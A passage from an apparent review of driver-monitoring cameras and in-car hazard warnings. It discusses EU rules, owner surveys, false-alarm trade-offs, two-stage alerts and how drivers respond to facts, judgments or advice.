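The alert must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. Drivers can switch it off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. The system must not identify the person it films and must keep its data within a closed loop. n-tv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026), a German news report, found that data-protection advocates were satisfied with the new cameras and that testers were annoyed by the beeping.

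The approval test may contribute to unnecessary beeping. A test driver, who by default wears no glasses or hat and has no beard, stares at a series of points in the cabin, and the car fails if it repeatedly misses one of them. Carmakers must design the system to minimise false alarms, but Deans and colleagues note that the regulation sets no numerical limit on them. A carmaker worried about failing therefore has an incentive to make the system too sensitive.

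The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023) covers only long visual distraction, on the grounds that the technology was still immature and that drivers and their seating positions vary widely. It does not cover a driver who types in two-second glances, or one who is looking ahead but thinking about something else. By July 2027, the Commission plans to adopt further requirements on intermittent distraction, cognitive and other non-visual distraction, body movements such as turning to look behind, and technical means of preventing distraction. The current approach is also spreading beyond Europe. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025) records that in March 2026 a United Nations forum adopted a regulation based on the EU one.

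### What Subaru owners reported

Subaru has sold cars with a similar system in the United States since the 2019 model year. It beeps three times and displays a message when the driver looks away for too long, and it has separate alerts for drowsiness. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) reports a survey of 3,475 owners for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. Subaru helped design the questionnaire.

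About 87% of owners drove with the system on every time or most times, and 5% never did. Of those who had set up a personal profile in the car, 4% had switched monitoring off in that profile. The most common reasons for switching it off were too many alerts and annoyance, each given by about 40% of the people who explained their choice, while 8% mentioned privacy.

Among owners who used the system at least occasionally, 64% agreed that it encouraged them to drive more safely and 63% that it helped them avoid distractions. Only 43% agreed that they looked away from the road less, which is odd if the alerts were working as intended. About 19% believed that an alert had helped them avoid a crash, but that figure is hard to interpret because drivers can't tell what would have happened without the alert.

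Many drivers reported false distraction alerts, but some of those alerts may have been correct. Nearly all users had received a distraction alert in the previous 30 days, and 28% had received ten or more. Among those who had ever received one, 43% said they hadn't been distracted on most or all of those occasions. When Cox and colleagues asked what drivers had been doing when they received alerts they considered false, 37% of those who reported such alerts mentioned the navigation, radio or climate controls, which most people would call a distraction in another driver.

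Just over half mentioned changing lanes. Subaru's system suppresses distraction alerts while the indicator is on, so Cox and colleagues suspect that many of these drivers hadn't signalled. Other alerts look like software errors. Some drivers who said they had rarely or never looked away reported alerts while shifting in their seat or touching their face.

The drowsiness alerts did worse. Of the 1,163 drivers who had received one, 81% said one had gone off when they weren't drowsy, and 12% said one had gone off when they were about to fall asleep. Some of the 81% may have been more tired than they realised.

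The survey probably makes the system look more popular than it would be with drivers in general. Only 1.7% of the 200,000 owners invited completed it, and 69% of respondents were over 60. Older drivers tend to be distracted less often, so they would hear fewer alerts. Cox and colleagues suggest that the people who switch the system off because it keeps beeping could also be the ones who most need it. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that the alerts changed how anyone drove.

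Suppliers report much larger benefits. Seeing Machines, which makes a monitoring system for commercial fleets, claims that the system reduces fatigue-related events by 93% and distracted driving by 68%. Deans and colleagues found no explanation of how the company had calculated these figures. Human analysts also review video of risky incidents and notify the fleet manager of confirmed fatigue, so even accurate figures might not apply to a private car whose system only sounds an alert.

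### How well current cars do it

For *Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025), the British magazine What Car? tested six new cars on a 10-mile route of main roads and country lanes. A driver drove one lap with full attention and a second with deliberate distractions of up to five seconds.

On the attentive lap, the Mazda CX-80, Lexus LBX, Kia EV3 and Volvo EX30 gave no false distraction alerts, while the MG HS gave two and the Leapmotor C10 three. In both the MG and the Leapmotor, one false alert was in effect triggered by another warning, which the driver was reading on the instrument panel. One lap per car is too little to establish a reliable rate, but it shows that carmakers can meet the same rule with very different results.

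Smaller design choices mattered too. The Lexus gave repeated alerts until the test driver raised the seat so that the camera could see their eyes. When something blocked the camera, the Volvo and the Kia reported the blockage, but the Lexus treated it as inattention. The Kia issued a tiredness warning after a single yawn. The Volvo's written alerts appeared at the top of the central touchscreen, so the driver had to look away from the road to read them.

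Euro NCAP has begun to penalise this kind of problem. Under its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), a test driver takes each car onto public roads and notes every irrelevant alert, and Euro NCAP can withhold points from a feature that drivers would find hard to accept. According to Deans and colleagues, the 2026 rules as they stood in mid-2025 also recommended no more than one false distraction alert per 20 hours of driving, which is one or two a month for someone who drives an hour a day. For drowsiness, the recommended limit was one false alert every two hours, or about 15 a month for the same driver, with a detection rate of only 40%. At those limits, a driver who became drowsy twice in that month would get about one correct alert for every 19 false ones.

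### Designing the alert

An alert can fix distraction almost at once because the driver only has to look up. But it can't make a driver less tired, so a drowsiness alert has to get the driver to stop driving, which is a much bigger step than looking up.

*HMI Design in the Context of DMS and Automation* (McKerral, Mulhall and colleagues, 2025) reports workshop ideas from 23 researchers, regulators and industry staff on how cars should respond to drowsy and distracted drivers. For drowsiness, participants suggested making it easier to stop, for example by proposing a nearby café or helping to arrange another driver. For distraction, they favoured alerts that direct attention back to the road, such as a sound from the direction of the hazard, over alerts that only tell drivers they are distracted. They also thought the car should take the situation into account, since looking at a phone and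 checking the mirrors too much call for different responses.

Their most useful principle is that the strength of the response should depend on how accurate the detection is. Stopping the car might be reasonable if the system is almost never wrong about an unconscious driver, but it would be dangerous if the system confused sunglasses with closed eyes. Cox and colleagues make the compatible suggestion of starting with a vibration and adding sound only if the distraction continues or recurs.

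These are expert opinions that the workshop didn't test on drivers. Five of the workshop paper's eight authors work for Seeing Machines, which has a commercial interest in cars making more use of driver monitoring.

### Letting gaze decide which warnings to give

A car that tracks where the driver is looking can adjust its other warnings, most simply by giving them earlier when the driver is looking away. Euro NCAP rewards cars that do this. According to Deans and colleagues, forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking must react at least 0.2 seconds earlier to qualify. Laboratories test this by driving a car towards a target with the driver watching the road, repeating the run with the driver looking away, and comparing when the system reacts. The car must switch to the earlier timing within a second of the driver looking away.

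In the pedestrian example, a gain of 0.2 seconds, from braking after 1.8 seconds instead of 2.0, lowers the speed at which the car hits the pedestrian from about 34 km/h to about 26 km/h.

An assistance system can also withhold warnings about things the driver has already seen. Researchers have tested a gaze-adaptive display of this kind with 41 drivers. The software has to combine the driver's line of sight, taken from the cabin camera, with the positions of road users, taken from the outside sensors. If the driver's gaze rests on a pedestrian for long enough, the system marks the pedestrian as seen and gives no warning. This could have spared the Renault drivers an icon about a crossing that was obvious to them.

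Withholding a warning because the driver seems to have seen a hazard is riskier than warning earlier because the driver seems to be looking away. A driver wrongly classified as looking away gets a warning slightly too early, but if the system wrongly marks a pedestrian as seen, the driver may get no warning at all. For example, a system that marked 100 hazards as seen and was right about 95 of them would prevent 95 unnecessary alarms but also remove five warnings that the driver needed.

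Many of those five errors would come from drivers who stare ahead while thinking about something else, since their gaze lands on the hazard just as an attentive driver's does. The danger can also change after the driver has seen it. Someone who noticed a pedestrian waiting at the kerb four seconds ago may not know that the pedestrian has started to cross, so the system should discard its estimate when the pedestrian moves, or after a few seconds even if the pedestrian stays still.

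It seems safest for the system to skip only the early, informative messages when the driver has looked at the hazard. A system like Renault's could leave out the early icon but still give the urgent alert, whatever the camera shows. If the system wrongly judged that the driver had noticed the hazard, the driver would still get a late warning.

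## When to warn, and the cost of false alarms

Once a system has scored the danger and estimated what the driver has seen, it must either warn or stay silent. Lowering the score threshold for a warning catches more dangers but produces more needless alerts. No threshold avoids both missed dangers and needless alerts, because safe and dangerous situations can get the same score. For example, a pedestrian who is about to step out looks much like one who is about to stop at the kerb.

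### Why most alerts are needless

Suppose a car approaches pedestrians, junctions and slowing vehicles 1,000 times, and one of those approaches is dangerous. Its warning system detects 95% of dangerous approaches and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. On average it gives 0.95 correct alerts and about 20 false ones (2% of 999), so only about one alert in 22 is correct, even though the system classifies 98% of approaches correctly.

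Catching more dangers barely changes this, because even if the system caught every one, only one alert in 21 would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. If only one approach in 10,000 is dangerous, which may be closer to ordinary driving, only about one in 210 of the original system's alerts is real.

Raising the threshold makes alerts more credible, but the system misses more dangerous approaches. The table assumes that the scores of safe and dangerous approaches follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with one approach in 1,000 dangerous. Only the threshold differs between rows.

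| Dangers caught | Safe approaches flagged | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8.5% | 1 in 87 |
| 95% | 2% | 1 in 22 |
| 90% | 0.8% | 1 in 10 |
| 69% | 0.07% | 1 in 2 |

In the last row, the system misses 31% of dangers instead of 5%. Engineers would need better sensors or better predictions to make half the alerts real and still catch 95% of dangers.

Designers of safety alarms generally prefer the upper rows. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach, in which a low threshold keeps missed events to a minimum but most alarms are false. This is reasonable because if missing one danger is as bad as giving 100 needless alerts, the system should warn whenever the chance of danger is above about 1%.

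But a needless alert can change how the driver responds to the next real one, so its harm may not be the small, fixed amount assumed in that argument. Researchers use "compliance" for a driver's readiness to act on a warning and "reliance" for the readiness to assume that silence means safety. According to Mahr et al. (2010), more false alarms reduce compliance, while more misses reduce reliance and make drivers check the road for themselves. A system that rarely misses can have the opposite effect. *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* (Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, 2002) describes experiments in which false alarms lowered trust and slowed braking, but excessive trust also caused significant delays.

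Real systems have done better than the 1-in-22 example. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) cites an American field test in which 66 people drove 49,000 miles with a collision warning system on. The system gave about one warning per 100 miles, including 0.45 false alarms. At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would get about 100 warnings, 45 of them false. Many of the other 55 could be about things the driver had already seen.

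### Too late or too early

The threshold also affects when a warning comes, because the score for a real danger normally rises as the danger gets closer. A high threshold can leave the driver too little time to react. In the example of the pedestrian 35 m ahead, a half-second delay was enough to cause a collision. Late warnings can also damage trust. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite a simulator study in which drivers neither trusted nor followed warnings that came after they had begun to brake.

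In their first experiment, Song and Wolfe tested how much an early warning helps. They showed 46 young drivers dashcam clips of real hazards and asked which side of the screen each hazard was on. In most of the clips with sound, three short beeps began between half a second before the first visible sign of the hazard and a tenth of a second after it. Drivers responded an average of 77 milliseconds after the first sign with the earliest beeps, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beeps began at the same moment as the sign. Even the latest beeps were better than none. The earliest beeps cut response times by about 0.4 seconds compared with silence, equivalent to 5.6 m of travel at 50 km/h, and reduced accuracy by only about 3 percentage points.

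Every clip in that experiment contained a hazard, so there were no false alarms. On the road, an early warning often concerns a danger that resolves itself. A system that warns four seconds ahead about anyone walking towards the kerb will mostly warn about people who then stop. If it waited until someone stepped into the road, it would avoid nearly all of those alerts, but at 50 km/h the car travels 14 m for each second of delay. Filtering out sensor noise involves a similar tradeoff on a smaller scale. If the score has to stay above the threshold for 0.3 seconds before an alert sounds, many momentary errors disappear, but the car travels about 4 m further before every genuine warning.

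Some evidence supports warning drivers well ahead. *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* describes an earlier study in which 30 people each drove through 16 collision scenarios in a city, and warnings 5 to 8 seconds before the collision improved safety most. At 50 km/h, a car travels 69 to 111 m in that time. Few systems can reliably forecast a pedestrian's path that far ahead, so a system that warns when it would help the driver most is likely to be wrong often.

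### Warning in two stages

A two-stage warning, a simpler form of Renault's graded alerts, eases the conflict by using two thresholds. The first stage requires no action, so it can come early and be wrong fairly often. The urgent second stage can come later, when the danger is close or nearly certain.

The second and fourth rows of the table can serve as the two stages. Over 10,000 approaches, ten of them dangerous, the driver would get about 209 quiet signals, which would cover nine or ten of the dangers. The driver would get only about 14 urgent alerts, seven of them real. The driver would hear urgent alerts rarely enough to take them seriously, and would still get a quiet signal for most of the dangers that the second stage missed. In a real car the second stage should do better, because it can use newer measurements.

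The two stages also need a suitable gap between them. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, tested gaps of 3, 5, 7 and 9 seconds on 32 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself at 100 km/h while the driver played Tetris on a phone. A voice said "attention please" and later, always 7 seconds before the car would reach an obstacle, "take over please". Drivers took over faster with gaps of 5 or 7 seconds than with 3 or 9. The researchers judged 5 seconds best because drivers also put their hands on the wheel quickly and reported good awareness of the situation.

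The 9-second gap gave drivers the most time, yet they reacted more slowly. Zhang and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that attention drifts again if nothing follows the first message. They measured awareness by the drivers' own ratings, which tend to track confidence. The drivers also had to stop a game and take hold of the wheel, so someone who is already steering may well do best with a shorter gap.

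### Alarms that drivers can and cannot explain

The false-alarm rate in the worked example combines two kinds of needless alert. A false alarm warns of a danger that isn't there, for example because of sensor noise. An unnecessary alarm warns of something real that the driver already knows about or doesn't need to act on. Lees and Lee suspected that drivers would treat the two differently, because a driver who can see what set off an alarm learns something about how the system works.

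Sixty-four drivers aged 20 to 35 took a 27-minute simulated drive through a city at 35 mph (56 km/h). They all met the same 17 events. In 12 of them, another vehicle did something mildly worrying, such as edging into the lane, but the driver didn't need to act. In the other five, critical events, the driver had to brake or steer to avoid a crash. The drivers were in four groups of 16, and half of each group also searched for phrases on a touchscreen while driving.

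| Group | Alarms for critical events | Other alarms | Average trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system | 5 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Unnecessary alarms | 5 | 12, during the harmless events | 3.8 |
| False alarms | 5 | 12, with the car 100 m before or after those events | 2.5 |
| No system | 0 | 0 | – |

Both imperfect systems were right in 5 of 17 alarms (29%), but drivers responded more to unnecessary alarms than to false ones. They braked after 82% of the unnecessary alarms and slowed by 12 km/h on average, compared with 35% and less than 1 km/h for the false alarms. The traffic explains part of this difference, because drivers without an alarm also braked for some of the harmless events, though less often.

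The more important result comes from four critical events that developed slowly enough for drivers to watch them unfold. By then, drivers who had been getting unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group. Those who had been getting false alarms slowed down less than drivers with accurate warnings and swerved more often, much like drivers with no system. Trust followed the same pattern. The group with unnecessary alarms trusted its system about as much as the group with accurate warnings (the difference between 3.8 and 3.3 could be due to chance), and the group with false alarms trusted its system less.

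Among the drivers doing the touchscreen task, all three warned groups, including the one with false alarms, lifted their foot off the accelerator sooner than the group without warnings. Among undistracted drivers, however, those with the accurate system reacted later than those with no system. Lees and Lee suspect that these drivers had begun to wait for the alarm. In the fifth critical event, when a parked car suddenly pulled out, no system made a measurable difference.

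The groups were so small that only large effects could show up, and collisions were too rare to compare. The simulator also gave twelve false alarms in about 16 miles, roughly 170 times the rate in the field test on real roads. A short simulator drive can't show whether a driver who gets one false alarm every few weeks would forgive or forget it, or would hear too few correct alarms to make up for it.

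### Later experiments

In *Cooperative warning systems*, Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum (2016) repeated part of the comparison with 80 drivers in a simulated city. Their system showed a picture in the driver's line of sight to warn of hidden road users, such as a cyclist behind parked cars. Half of the warned drivers also heard a tone. Each warned driver received twelve correct warnings, and some also received eight wrong ones, which made their system 60% reliable. The researchers counted a near miss whenever a driver came within one second of the other road user.

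| Warnings | Near misses, picture and tone | Near misses, picture only |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 12% | 6% |
| 60% correct, the rest unnecessary | 1% | 16% |
| 60% correct, the rest false | 19% | 9% |

Without any warnings, the figure was 78%. With the tone, false alarms made near misses more common and unnecessary alarms did not, which agrees with Lees and Lee's results. This loss of response after too many false alarms is called the cry-wolf effect. With the picture alone, the differences between the three systems could be due to chance. Perhaps drivers forgave silent mistakes more easily, or perhaps glancing at a picture already in front of them took little effort. Each warned group had only ten drivers, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the gap between any warning and none is too large to dismiss.

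Not every study finds unnecessary alarms harmless. Naujoks and colleagues cite a 2001 simulator experiment in which both false and unnecessary alarms made drivers less willing to follow warnings. Roadside objects triggered the unnecessary alarms, and drivers may not have realized this. Understanding the cause seems to matter outside these experiments too. A 2016 review, *Use, perceptions, and benefits of automotive technologies among aging drivers*, reports that older drivers were more forgiving of false alarms when they understood the cause.

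Very unreliable warnings can make drivers respond much less accurately. *Integrating Automobile Multiple Intelligent Warning Systems* (Ho, 2006), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, describes a simulator experiment in which distracted drivers heard warnings of collisions in front and behind and of drifting out of the lane to either side. Three-quarters of the warnings were true in one condition and one-quarter in the other. The less reliable warnings cut the accuracy of drivers' responses by more than 40% and provoked negative emotions. Ho also compared a single master alarm with a distinct sound for each danger. Drivers performed equally well with both but preferred the distinct sounds.

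In Song and Wolfe's second experiment, half of the clips now contained no hazard, and the warning beeps were right either 80% or 50% of the time. The 48 drivers detected hazards no faster with either version than with no beeps. Even the 80% version gave each driver 20 false alarms in one session, and Song and Wolfe suggest that drivers may stop listening after a certain number of mistakes, whatever the percentage.

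This is hard to reconcile with the large benefit that Naujoks and colleagues found at 60% reliability. One likely reason for the difference is how much drivers could see without help. Song and Wolfe's participants only had to look for visible hazards, and they found over 90% of them, whereas the hazards in Naujoks and colleagues' simulator were hidden. Lees and Lee's distracted drivers also gained something from a system that was usually wrong. An unreliable warning probably helps most when drivers would otherwise have missed the hazard, and does little for those already watching it.

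### Annoyance and switching off

Warnings stay on in simulator studies, but car owners can often disable them, as some Subaru owners did with distraction alerts. National Collision Repairer's *Behaviour patterns may limit ADAS ability to lower crashes*, an Australian trade report, mentions an insurer's study in which one in five drivers turned warnings off because they found them annoying or unnecessary. It also describes American research in which drivers with urgent warnings sped slightly more with each month of use.

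In 2023, observers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked the settings in more than 2,000 cars that owners had brought to dealerships of six carmakers around Washington, DC. Mueller reports in *Advanced driver assistance*, the institute's overview, that automatic emergency braking was on in 93% of cars, but lane departure warning was on in only 57% of the cars that had it without lane departure prevention, which steers or brakes to keep the car in its lane.

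Both figures come from a small part of the sample. In the original report, *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024), only 293 cars let the owner switch emergency braking off and kept that setting the next time the car started. Just 22 cars had lane warning without prevention. In that report, the warning was on in 13 of the 22 (59%), slightly different from Mueller's figure. It was on in all 12 Mazdas but only one of the ten Hyundais. The Hyundais beeped, whereas Mazda drivers could choose a vibration instead. With so few cars, the result is better evidence about these two designs than about lane warnings in general.

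The larger sample supports the idea that the type of alert matters. Of all 2,384 cars with some kind of lane system, 87% had it switched on. The rate was lowest in Kias (56%) and Hyundais (63%), the two makes that relied mainly on sound. Cox and colleagues also cite a field study in which drivers given a choice preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by nine to one. Lane warnings are especially likely to annoy drivers because they are much more frequent than collision warnings and go off whenever someone changes lanes without indicating, which many people do.

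Audible warnings were unpopular for speeding too. A visual warning was on in 70% of the cars that offered one, but an optional audible warning was on in only 14% of the cars that had it. Factory settings, as well as dislike, may explain the low use of sound. At least one Mazda model left the factory with its speed warnings off, and only 2% of Mazdas had the audible warning on.

Redesign seems to have led more drivers to keep lane systems on. In a similar survey in 2016, only 51% were on. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) attributes the rise partly to vibration replacing sound and partly to carmakers moving the off switch from a button to a settings menu. Systems controlled through a menu were 15% more likely to be on, after allowing for differences such as the make and age of the car. But Mazdas and Volvos, whose owners rarely switched the systems off,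 made up 60% of the 2023 sample, so the true improvement may be smaller.

The setting also doesn't show whether drivers pay attention to the alerts. Hiding the switch in a menu keeps the system on but doesn't make its alerts more useful, and an annoyed driver who can't find the switch can still learn to ignore the sound.

### What the remedies cost

Lees and Lee conclude that designers should put more effort into removing false alarms than unnecessary ones. That seems right for urgent sounds, but removing false alarms depends largely on better sensors and software. Without those improvements, every available remedy involves a trade-off.

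Drivers react slightly later when the first stage of a warning is quieter. In Naujoks and colleagues' experiment, drivers who saw only the picture started braking about 0.1 seconds later than those who also heard the tone, and pressed the pedal harder. These drivers were looking at the road, with the picture in front of them, but a driver looking down at a phone could miss it. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* found that drivers moved aside sooner for an approaching emergency vehicle after a sound than after a visual alert, and it recommends keeping combined signals for urgent cases such as forward collision warnings. A sensible compromise might be a silent first stage that adds a sound only if the cabin camera shows the driver looking away.

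Drivers can make a system more tolerable by lowering its sensitivity, but those who get the most alerts have the strongest reason to do so, and some of them get so many because they drive dangerously. In the IIHS survey, drivers who had switched on audible speed alerts were more likely than those with only visual ones to have set them to start at 10 mph or more over the limit. Cox and colleagues suggest setting the margin as a percentage of the limit instead. With an 11% margin, the alert would come at about 78 mph on a 70 mph motorway and 28 mph on a 25 mph street, where a fixed 10 mph margin would let a driver reach 35 mph without an alert.

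Suppressing alerts about things the driver has already seen directly addresses the cause of unnecessary alarms, but it may withhold a needed warning. In a dissertation on assistance that adapts to the driver's predicted need for support, Reinmüller (2019) noted that the actual effect of such assistance on driving was still unclear.

If unnecessary alarms teach drivers what the system can detect, removing them also takes away that information. Lees and Lee warn that making a system more complex and adaptive to cut false alarms could undermine trust, because the remaining alarms and misses would be harder to understand. A driver who gets an alert for a pedestrian at the kerb on one trip and none on the next cannot tell whether the car withheld the alert or failed to detect the pedestrian. A faint mark on the display could confirm that the system had detected the pedestrian, but it would also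 give the driver one more thing to look at.

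## Whether to give the driver facts, judgments or advice

A warning can give the driver a fact, a judgment or advice. If someone is driving at 58 km/h where the limit is 50, the car could display the number 58, a thumbs down or the words "slow down". The number is a fact, and the driver still has to compare it with the limit and decide what to do. The thumbs down is a judgment, which saves the driver the comparison. "Slow down" is advice, and the driver only has to decide whether to follow it.

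### An experiment with all three

In *Information, Assessment, or Decision*, Picco, Stuiver and colleagues used a driving simulator to compare giving drivers facts, judgments or advice. After a practice run, each participant drove the same ten-minute route four times, once without feedback and once with each kind of message, in varying order. The route ran along a country road, through a village and onto a motorway. Nobody told the participants to obey the speed limit.

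The messages appeared in two small squares at the lower right of the screen, one for speed and one for the distance to the car ahead. The numbers were always visible. The thumb turned down, or the advice changed from "no change needed" to "slow down", when the driver exceeded the limit by more than 5.4 km/h. The message changed back only when the driver was within 1.8 km/h of the limit, which kept it from flickering. The negative distance message appeared when the headway fell below 1.2 seconds.

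The driving results cover 27 people, and the acceptance scores cover 29.

| Measure | No feedback | Numbers | Thumb | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time above the speed limit | 22.1% | 26.1% | 24.3% | 20.1% |
| Time with a headway under 2 s | 19.7% | 23.2% | 17.7% | 15.9% |
| Average speed on a motorway stretch (limit 100 km/h) | 100.2 km/h | 101.5 km/h | 99.9 km/h | 99.0 km/h |
| Acceptance of the speed message (0 to 100) | – | 70.4 | 60.4 | 52.1 |

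When given numbers, drivers spent about 4 percentage points more of the trip above the speed limit than with no feedback, or roughly 24 seconds more in a ten-minute drive. This difference was statistically significant. When given advice, they spent 2 points less, or about 12 seconds, which could easily be chance. Their time above the limit with advice was significantly lower than the average of all four drives, but the drives with numbers had raised that average.

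The harm from showing numbers is surprising, since the drivers already had a speedometer. Picco and colleagues suggest that a precise figure made people feel safer and so more willing to go fast. Alternatively, it may have helped them settle just above the limit, at a speed they considered tolerable.

The thumb made no measurable difference, probably because drivers already knew when they were speeding. Picco and colleagues conclude that speeding is mainly a matter of motivation. On this view, drivers who speed are like the driver in the first section who knows of a danger but accepts it, so telling them that they are going too fast gives them no new reason to slow down.

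The thresholds may also have weakened the thumb and the advice. A driver doing 54 km/h in a 50 km/h zone could get a thumbs up. On the motorway, a driver 40 m behind another car at 100 km/h could read "no change needed", even though the study counted that headway of 1.4 seconds as too close.

### What drivers liked, and what 27 drivers can't show

Drivers accepted speed numbers most and speed advice least. Afterwards, they complained to the researchers mainly about being told what to do, and some felt they could judge the right behaviour better than the car. Acceptance was about 18 points higher for numbers than for advice, but the confidence interval ran from 2 to 34, so the true difference could be anything from trivial to very large.

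None of the distance messages stood out, and all scored around 50. Metres may be hard to use, since a gap of 33 m gives a comfortable headway of 2.4 seconds at 50 km/h but only 1.2 seconds at 100 km/h.

The study suggests that carmakers shouldn't choose a message by asking drivers which one they prefer, but it doesn't establish that advice works. If advice does cut speeding by 2 points, an experiment with 27 people could easily miss it. The researchers also tested several measures on several stretches of road, which made a significant result by chance more likely. The finding that numbers do harm therefore needs to be replicated before anyone designs a dashboard around it.

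Picco and colleagues point to the 2.5 km/h difference in motorway speed between numbers and advice, and use an earlier study to estimate that such a change would cut crashes by about 7.5%. But the comparison between advice and no feedback is more relevant, and that difference was 1.2 km/h and not significant. Picco and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have followed the advice because they could tell from it what the researchers wanted. That motive would be weaker in everyday driving.

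Rewards have a better record than feedback alone. In an on-road experiment that Picco and colleagues describe, drivers who got only feedback about speeding behaved like those who got nothing, while drivers who could earn money slowed down, whether or not they also got feedback. In a Dutch trial of insurance that charged young drivers according to how they drove, speeds fell even though most participants never logged in to see their feedback.

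### Intelligent speed assistance

The EU has put speed feedback into every new car. Intelligent speed assistance compares the car's speed with the limit and responds when the driver exceeds it. New models have needed it since July 2022 and all new cars since July 2024. The car identifies the limit with a camera that reads road signs, with a map or with both, and shows it to the driver. Carmakers can then choose from four responses:

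- A visual signal, followed by a sound if the driver keeps speeding.
- A visual signal, followed by a vibration if the driver keeps speeding.
- An accelerator pedal that pushes back against the driver's foot.
- Speed control, in which the car gently slows itself.

The displayed limit is a fact, and the beep is a judgment. The pedal comes closest to advice, since the driver feels it as a suggestion to ease off. Speed control is an intervention, although drivers can override both it and the pedal by pressing the accelerator harder. They can also switch the whole system off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

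In the best-known field trial, researchers in the Swedish city of Lund fitted 284 vehicles in 2000 and 2001 with an accelerator pedal that pushed back at the speed limit. People drove the vehicles for 5 to 11 months. Drivers kept to the limits considerably better, and their journeys took no longer. In a later British trial, 79 people drove cars that kept to the speed limit unless the driver overrode the system. Speeding fell in that trial too, but drivers tended to override the system on the roads where it was most needed.

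These results may not apply to a car that only beeps. A pedal acts just when the driver presses too hard and doesn't bother passengers, whereas a beep is easy to resent. In the American survey of cars at dealerships, few owners had switched on an optional audible speed warning. The European rule requires the system to turn on at every start, but drivers can still routinely turn it off. Misread signs and outdated maps cause false alarms, which give even careful drivers a reason to do so.

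### Dangers that drivers can't see yet

Speed is an unusual subject for a message because drivers can read it off the dashboard, whereas they may not know that a pedestrian is standing behind a van. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) calls a hazard invisible if something blocks it from view at first and the driver has to infer it from the surroundings. A message about an invisible hazard can tell drivers something new, but they can't check it by looking.

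*Understanding and Modeling Effectiveness of Predictive Risk Notifications for Early Assistance* (Maruyama, Koyama and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of spoken notices on public roads. Over three days, 28 drivers followed set courses through two urban areas. The car gave a notice when it came within a set distance of a place where the researchers had already identified a potential risk. After each place, the drivers said how the notice had changed their awareness and how useful it had been.

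Notices worked better when they concerned uncertainty at a place the driver could see, such as whether a visible cyclist will pull out. They also worked better when phrased as questions or worded from the perspective of the road user who might cause the danger. "Has that cyclist seen you?" would do both. Older drivers benefited less from the notices than younger drivers.

A question may work partly because it can't be wrong in the way a statement can. An announcement that a cyclist is pulling out is a false alarm if the cyclist stays put. A question about whether the cyclist might pull out prompts the driver to look, and a driver who sees the cyclist waiting has no particular reason to trust the system less. Honda's presentation of its planned system similarly uses tentative wording for potential risks, such as "An oncoming vehicle may come out".

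Maruyama and colleagues also built a model to predict how drivers would rate each notice. It predicted positive ratings well but not negative ones. A carmaker could therefore use it to identify notices that drivers would welcome, but not those that would irritate them.

These results all come from drivers' own ratings, which are a poor measure of awareness. A driver who has just heard a question about a cyclist can't easily tell whether they would have thought of the cyclist anyway. The results are a reasonable guide to which wording drivers find helpful, but they don't show that anyone slowed down sooner.

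In the Renault trial, an icon told drivers that they were approaching a sharp bend, and half of them said it made them more cautious. Then a light bar and another icon warned that the bend might hide an obstacle. Seven of the 12 drivers didn't notice the light, nine didn't notice the icon, and only one understood that something might be in the road. Koustanaï and colleagues think the drivers were busy steering and watching for oncoming cars, which they considered the real danger. A warning about a hidden danger has to be quick to understand, because drivers are also attending to things they can see.

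Early notice can still change what drivers do. Noda, Kawachi and colleagues, in *Provision of Information to Encourage Driver Preparing Behavior toward Potential Risks*, gave simulator drivers information as they approached junctions, based on how they were driving, and found that they prepared for potential risks more often. The researchers hope that such preparation will become a habit. (Warnings about accident hotspots, which rely on crash records instead of sensors, are another kind of early notice.)

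### Guiding the driver's eyes

A system can draw the driver's gaze to a hazard instead of describing it. In *Simple gaze-contingent cues guide eye movements*, 13 people drove through simulated junctions, and a cue highlighted the left or right side at half of them. Drivers' eyes moved towards the highlighted side, but their driving didn't change. The paper's interpretation is that the cues don't interfere with driving. The result could equally mean that looking towards the highlighted side doesn't help much when there is nothing dangerous there.

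Pomarjanschi, Dorr and Barth, in *Gaze Guidance Reduces the Number of Collisions with Pedestrians*, tested gaze guidance in dangerous situations. Their 30 drivers did mental tasks meant to distract them from driving, and those with gaze guidance hit fewer pedestrians. This fits the studies of false alarms, where warnings helped most when drivers would otherwise have missed the hazard.

Both experiments depended on the software having the hazard's location. *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (2025) deals with hazards that the car's software has not been trained to recognise, such as an unusual object in the road. It proposes a system for moments when the driver needs to take over from a partly automated car. The system would estimate which parts of the scene deserve attention, compare them with where the driver is looking, and use a head-up display and a sound to break the driver's fixation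 and redirect their gaze. It still needs testing on drivers. The main difficulty is that what stands out in an image isn't always dangerous, so the system could draw a driver's eyes from a child to a bright billboard.

A system can also judge how well the driver looks around in general. Tada and Nishida (2024) built one that tracks drivers' scanning and gives spoken advice based on professional instructors' knowledge. Its judgments matched an instructor's with over 80% accuracy. That is promising for a coaching tool, but many drivers would still hear criticism that an instructor wouldn't have given.

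### Warnings at junctions

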